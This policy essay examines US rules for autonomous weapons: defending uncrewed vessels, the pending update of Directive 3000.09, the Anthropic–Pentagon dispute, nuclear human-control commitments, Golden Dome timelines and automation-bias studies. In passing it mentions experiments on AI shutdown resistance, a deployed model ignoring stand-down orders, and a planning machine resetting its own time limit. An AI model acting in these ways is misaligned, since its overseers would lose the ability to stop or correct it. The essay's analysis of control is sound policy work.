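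One argument for allowing force to defend an uncrewed naval vessel is that the vessel belongs to a government, so an attack on it can be an attack on that government. In its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single military vessel might justify self-defence. American rules of engagement also give commanders a right and a duty to defend their units, and a commander ashore could regard an uncrewed vessel as part of the unit. Guards may use deadly force to protect certain property, such as assets vital to national security. Finally, if uncrewed vessels could never defend themselves, anybody could seize them at little risk.

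The argument against allowing force to protect an uncrewed vessel is that self-defence is easiest to justify when it saves lives. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and killing a boat's crew to save a machine will often fail that test. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a strike because it might have killed about 150 people, which would not have been proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He was deciding whether to retaliate, but the same comparison applies to defence. It is also harder to show that force is necessary, because an uncrewed vessel can often sail away, wipe its data or sink itself.

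The better view is that the machine has no right of its own. A government may sometimes use force, including through a machine, to protect its property, but it must judge whether the property is worth the lives at risk. If it makes that judgement in advance, it should probably allow much less force to protect an empty boat than a crewed one. The exemption in the 2023 directive applies the same standard to a cheap sensor as to a vessel that guards an aircraft carrier.

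### The update ordered in June 2026

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 the president gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year afterwards (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline fell on 3 September, and an opinion article that week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, still treated the update as pending. No new version seems to have been publicly reported by early December. The Pentagon could have issued one without announcing it, but the 2023 directive remains the latest public text.

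The memorandum calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Gallego feared that a rushed update would weaken testing and cause friendly-fire deaths. Michael Horowitz, the former official who led the 2023 revision, was less concerned and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to make human judgement over the use of force a legal requirement.

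CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover the software that picks targets as well as the drones and missiles that hit them. Under its proposed definition, a program that assigned targets to a hundred drones would count as an autonomous weapon if no operator had to intervene. This would help with systems that defend and retaliate, because the program that coordinates the defence could also choose when to strike back. CSIS also wants the armed forces to field autonomous systems faster, and warns that Russia is already learning from such systems in Ukraine. A wider definition would put more software through senior review, which might slow fielding unless the Pentagon added reviewers.

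### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The update followed a public dispute over who decides how the military may use AI. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the president told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Hegseth then ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it.

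Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. It held that military law and the chain of command should set the limits, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own.

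Missile defence shows how much the dispute depended on definitions. The Washington Post reported in February that Pentagon officials had asked whether they could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile. A defence official claimed that Amodei had answered, in effect, that they could call the company and work it out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to allow missile defence. But the directive classes a missile defence that fires unless a person stops it as an autonomous weapon, so a rule of "no autonomous weapons" could forbid the use that both sides said they accepted.

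Anthropic and the Pentagon both had a reasonable point. Anthropic knew more about how its models fail, and the experiments on shutdown resistance give some support to its doubts about their reliability. But a commander can't ask a supplier for permission while a missile is in the air, and elected governments have a stronger claim than companies to decide how armies fight.

The June memorandum adopted the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces rely on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

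An off switch held by the supplier would be a serious weakness in wartime, because an enemy who broke into the company could disarm the troops. Removing it also removes a possible check, because a developer who discovered that a deployed model ignored stand-down orders could warn the government but could not disable the model. Safety would then depend on officials acting on the warning and having a working switch of their own.

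### Separate rules for nuclear weapons

Directive 3000.09 has no special provisions for nuclear weapons, but other American commitments address them. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is short and has no means of verification. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could let AI interpret warning data and recommend a response.

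An American law passed the following month is more precise. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. A *positive human action* is something a person must do, such as turning a key, rather than merely not objecting. The principle would rule out a human on the loop. It would also conflict with Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American dead hand, because people would still have to act to execute the responses the president had chosen in advance.

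The act also mentions validating communications from command authorities, which relates to the problem of forged orders. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty.

A stricter rule on nuclear weapons is probably no longer in force. A framework issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 in October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The June 2026 memorandum rescinded National Security Memorandum-25 "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. It also called for a new governance policy and a classified annex, either of which could restore the rule.

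Congress may replace the current rule with a firmer one. NOTUS reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. The bill would also require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the House version as sparser and said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass.

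### Golden Dome and the three-minute target

Golden Dome is a planned missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025 to protect the whole United States. It would include interceptors in orbit that destroy missiles while their engines are still burning. The announcement of contracts for much of the work, worth up to $151 billion, asked companies to use AI where possible. Neither the order nor the announcement specified whether a person would approve each interception.

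A human would have very little time to authorise an intercept while the missile's engines are still burning. A solid-fuelled intercontinental missile burns for about three minutes. If satellites need 45 seconds to detect the launch and establish a track, and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach the missile, 35 seconds remain for the decision. An officer who takes 15 seconds could just decide in time, but a president who needs three to seven minutes could not. If the first layer of defence misses, later layers have perhaps 20 minutes while the warheads coast through space, so the case for automating them is much weaker.

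It is unclear whether the directive's exemption would cover the shield. The exemption applies to defending "installations with personnel", including with weapons based elsewhere. An air base clearly qualifies, but a city may not count as an installation. If it doesn't, the orbital interceptors would need senior review unless they were semi-autonomous or received a waiver.

A mistaken interception would usually do much less harm than a mistaken nuclear strike, because the interceptor would hit nothing. The worst error might be to destroy a rocket carrying astronauts or a satellite, whose bright flame could be mistaken for a missile's. Countries announce most such launches, so designers could set limits in advance that prevent the system from firing at them.

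### How often people overrule a machine

The exemptions for lethal autonomous defence depend on a supervisor noticing an error and intervening. Hawley doubted that Patriot crews would do this, and laboratory experiments give his view some support.

An early study, *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their other instruments showed that it was wrong.

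*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 participants. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of the images from memory and choose whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot gave advice, and participants could then change their decision. The advice was random, but participants reversed their decision in most cases where the robot disagreed with them. According to the researchers' university, participants' first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final answers about 50 per cent.

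Participants saw the images so briefly that they had good reason to doubt themselves, and they did not learn during the task that the robot was guessing. An officer with a clear radar picture might be less willing to change their mind. But the Gettysburg's crew also had poor information and equipment that they wrongly believed was working.

People's reliance on AI advice seems to depend on their experience with AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could then switch their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore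 move military operators from distrust to overconfidence. However, the participants were members of the public, and trained operators may respond differently.

Few experiments vary the time available. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2024) reports one that did, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their overall performance, but in 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this happen more often, but it did seem to make the errors worse, because the experts moved further towards the bad advice. With only 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in frequency.

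The rates in these experiments range from 7 per cent to well over half, partly because the measures differ. The pathologists were experts doing a familiar job with a useful aid, while Holbrook's participants were novices whose aid was useless. An air defence crew may fall between the two, because it is trained but has very little experience of the machine being wrong.

Lack of time also limits what better judgement can achieve. Suppose a supervisor has time to react to half of a machine's wrong shots, and overrules the machine in 40 per cent of those cases. The supervisor then stops one wrong shot in five. If training raised the 40 per cent to 80, the supervisor would stop two in five. Even a supervisor with perfect judgement would stop only half, because the other half happen too quickly to stop.

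### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

People can control an automated weapon in three main ways, and many systems combine them.

| Form of control | Decision needed in the moment | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes, for every shot | The weapon does not fire |
| Veto | Yes, to stop a wrong shot | The weapon fires |
| Limits on area, target type and duration | No | The weapon fires inside the limits and holds fire outside them |

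Only limits set in advance keep working when the attack is faster than the supervisor. They can also greatly reduce the number of opportunities for error. If harmless craft that resemble the target appear at a steady rate, the expected number that the weapon will meet is

N = r × A × T,

where r is the number per square nautical mile per hour, A is the area and T is the time in hours. Take a busy strait with one such craft per 1,000 square nautical miles per hour. A weapon that may fire within ten nautical miles for a whole day would meet about 7.5 of them. If it may fire only within three nautical miles, for six hours, the number falls to 0.17. That is a reduction of about 98 per cent, and it does not depend on anybody staying alert. The cost is that the weapon gets fewer attempts at a real attacker, or none if the attacker can fire from beyond three miles.

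A limit on target type works only if the target is described precisely enough. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were such a limit, but they were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. People who set limits can also have automation bias, for instance by accepting a manufacturer's default settings, but they have hours to consult a colleague or run a test.

A time limit can also stop a machine without a stand-down order. If permission to fire lapses after 30 minutes unless a commander renews it, an enemy cannot keep the weapon firing by cutting the radio link. However, the enemy can jam the renewal and wait for the weapon to stop firing. Extending the permission to six hours makes this much harder, but leaves a malfunctioning weapon out of control for longer. If the machine can plan, the timer must also be somewhere the machine cannot reset it.

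Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions" or, if they can't, to stop or get input from an operator. It sets no maximum time or area, so a weapon that defended itself anywhere in the Red Sea for six months would meet the requirement if its commander intended that.
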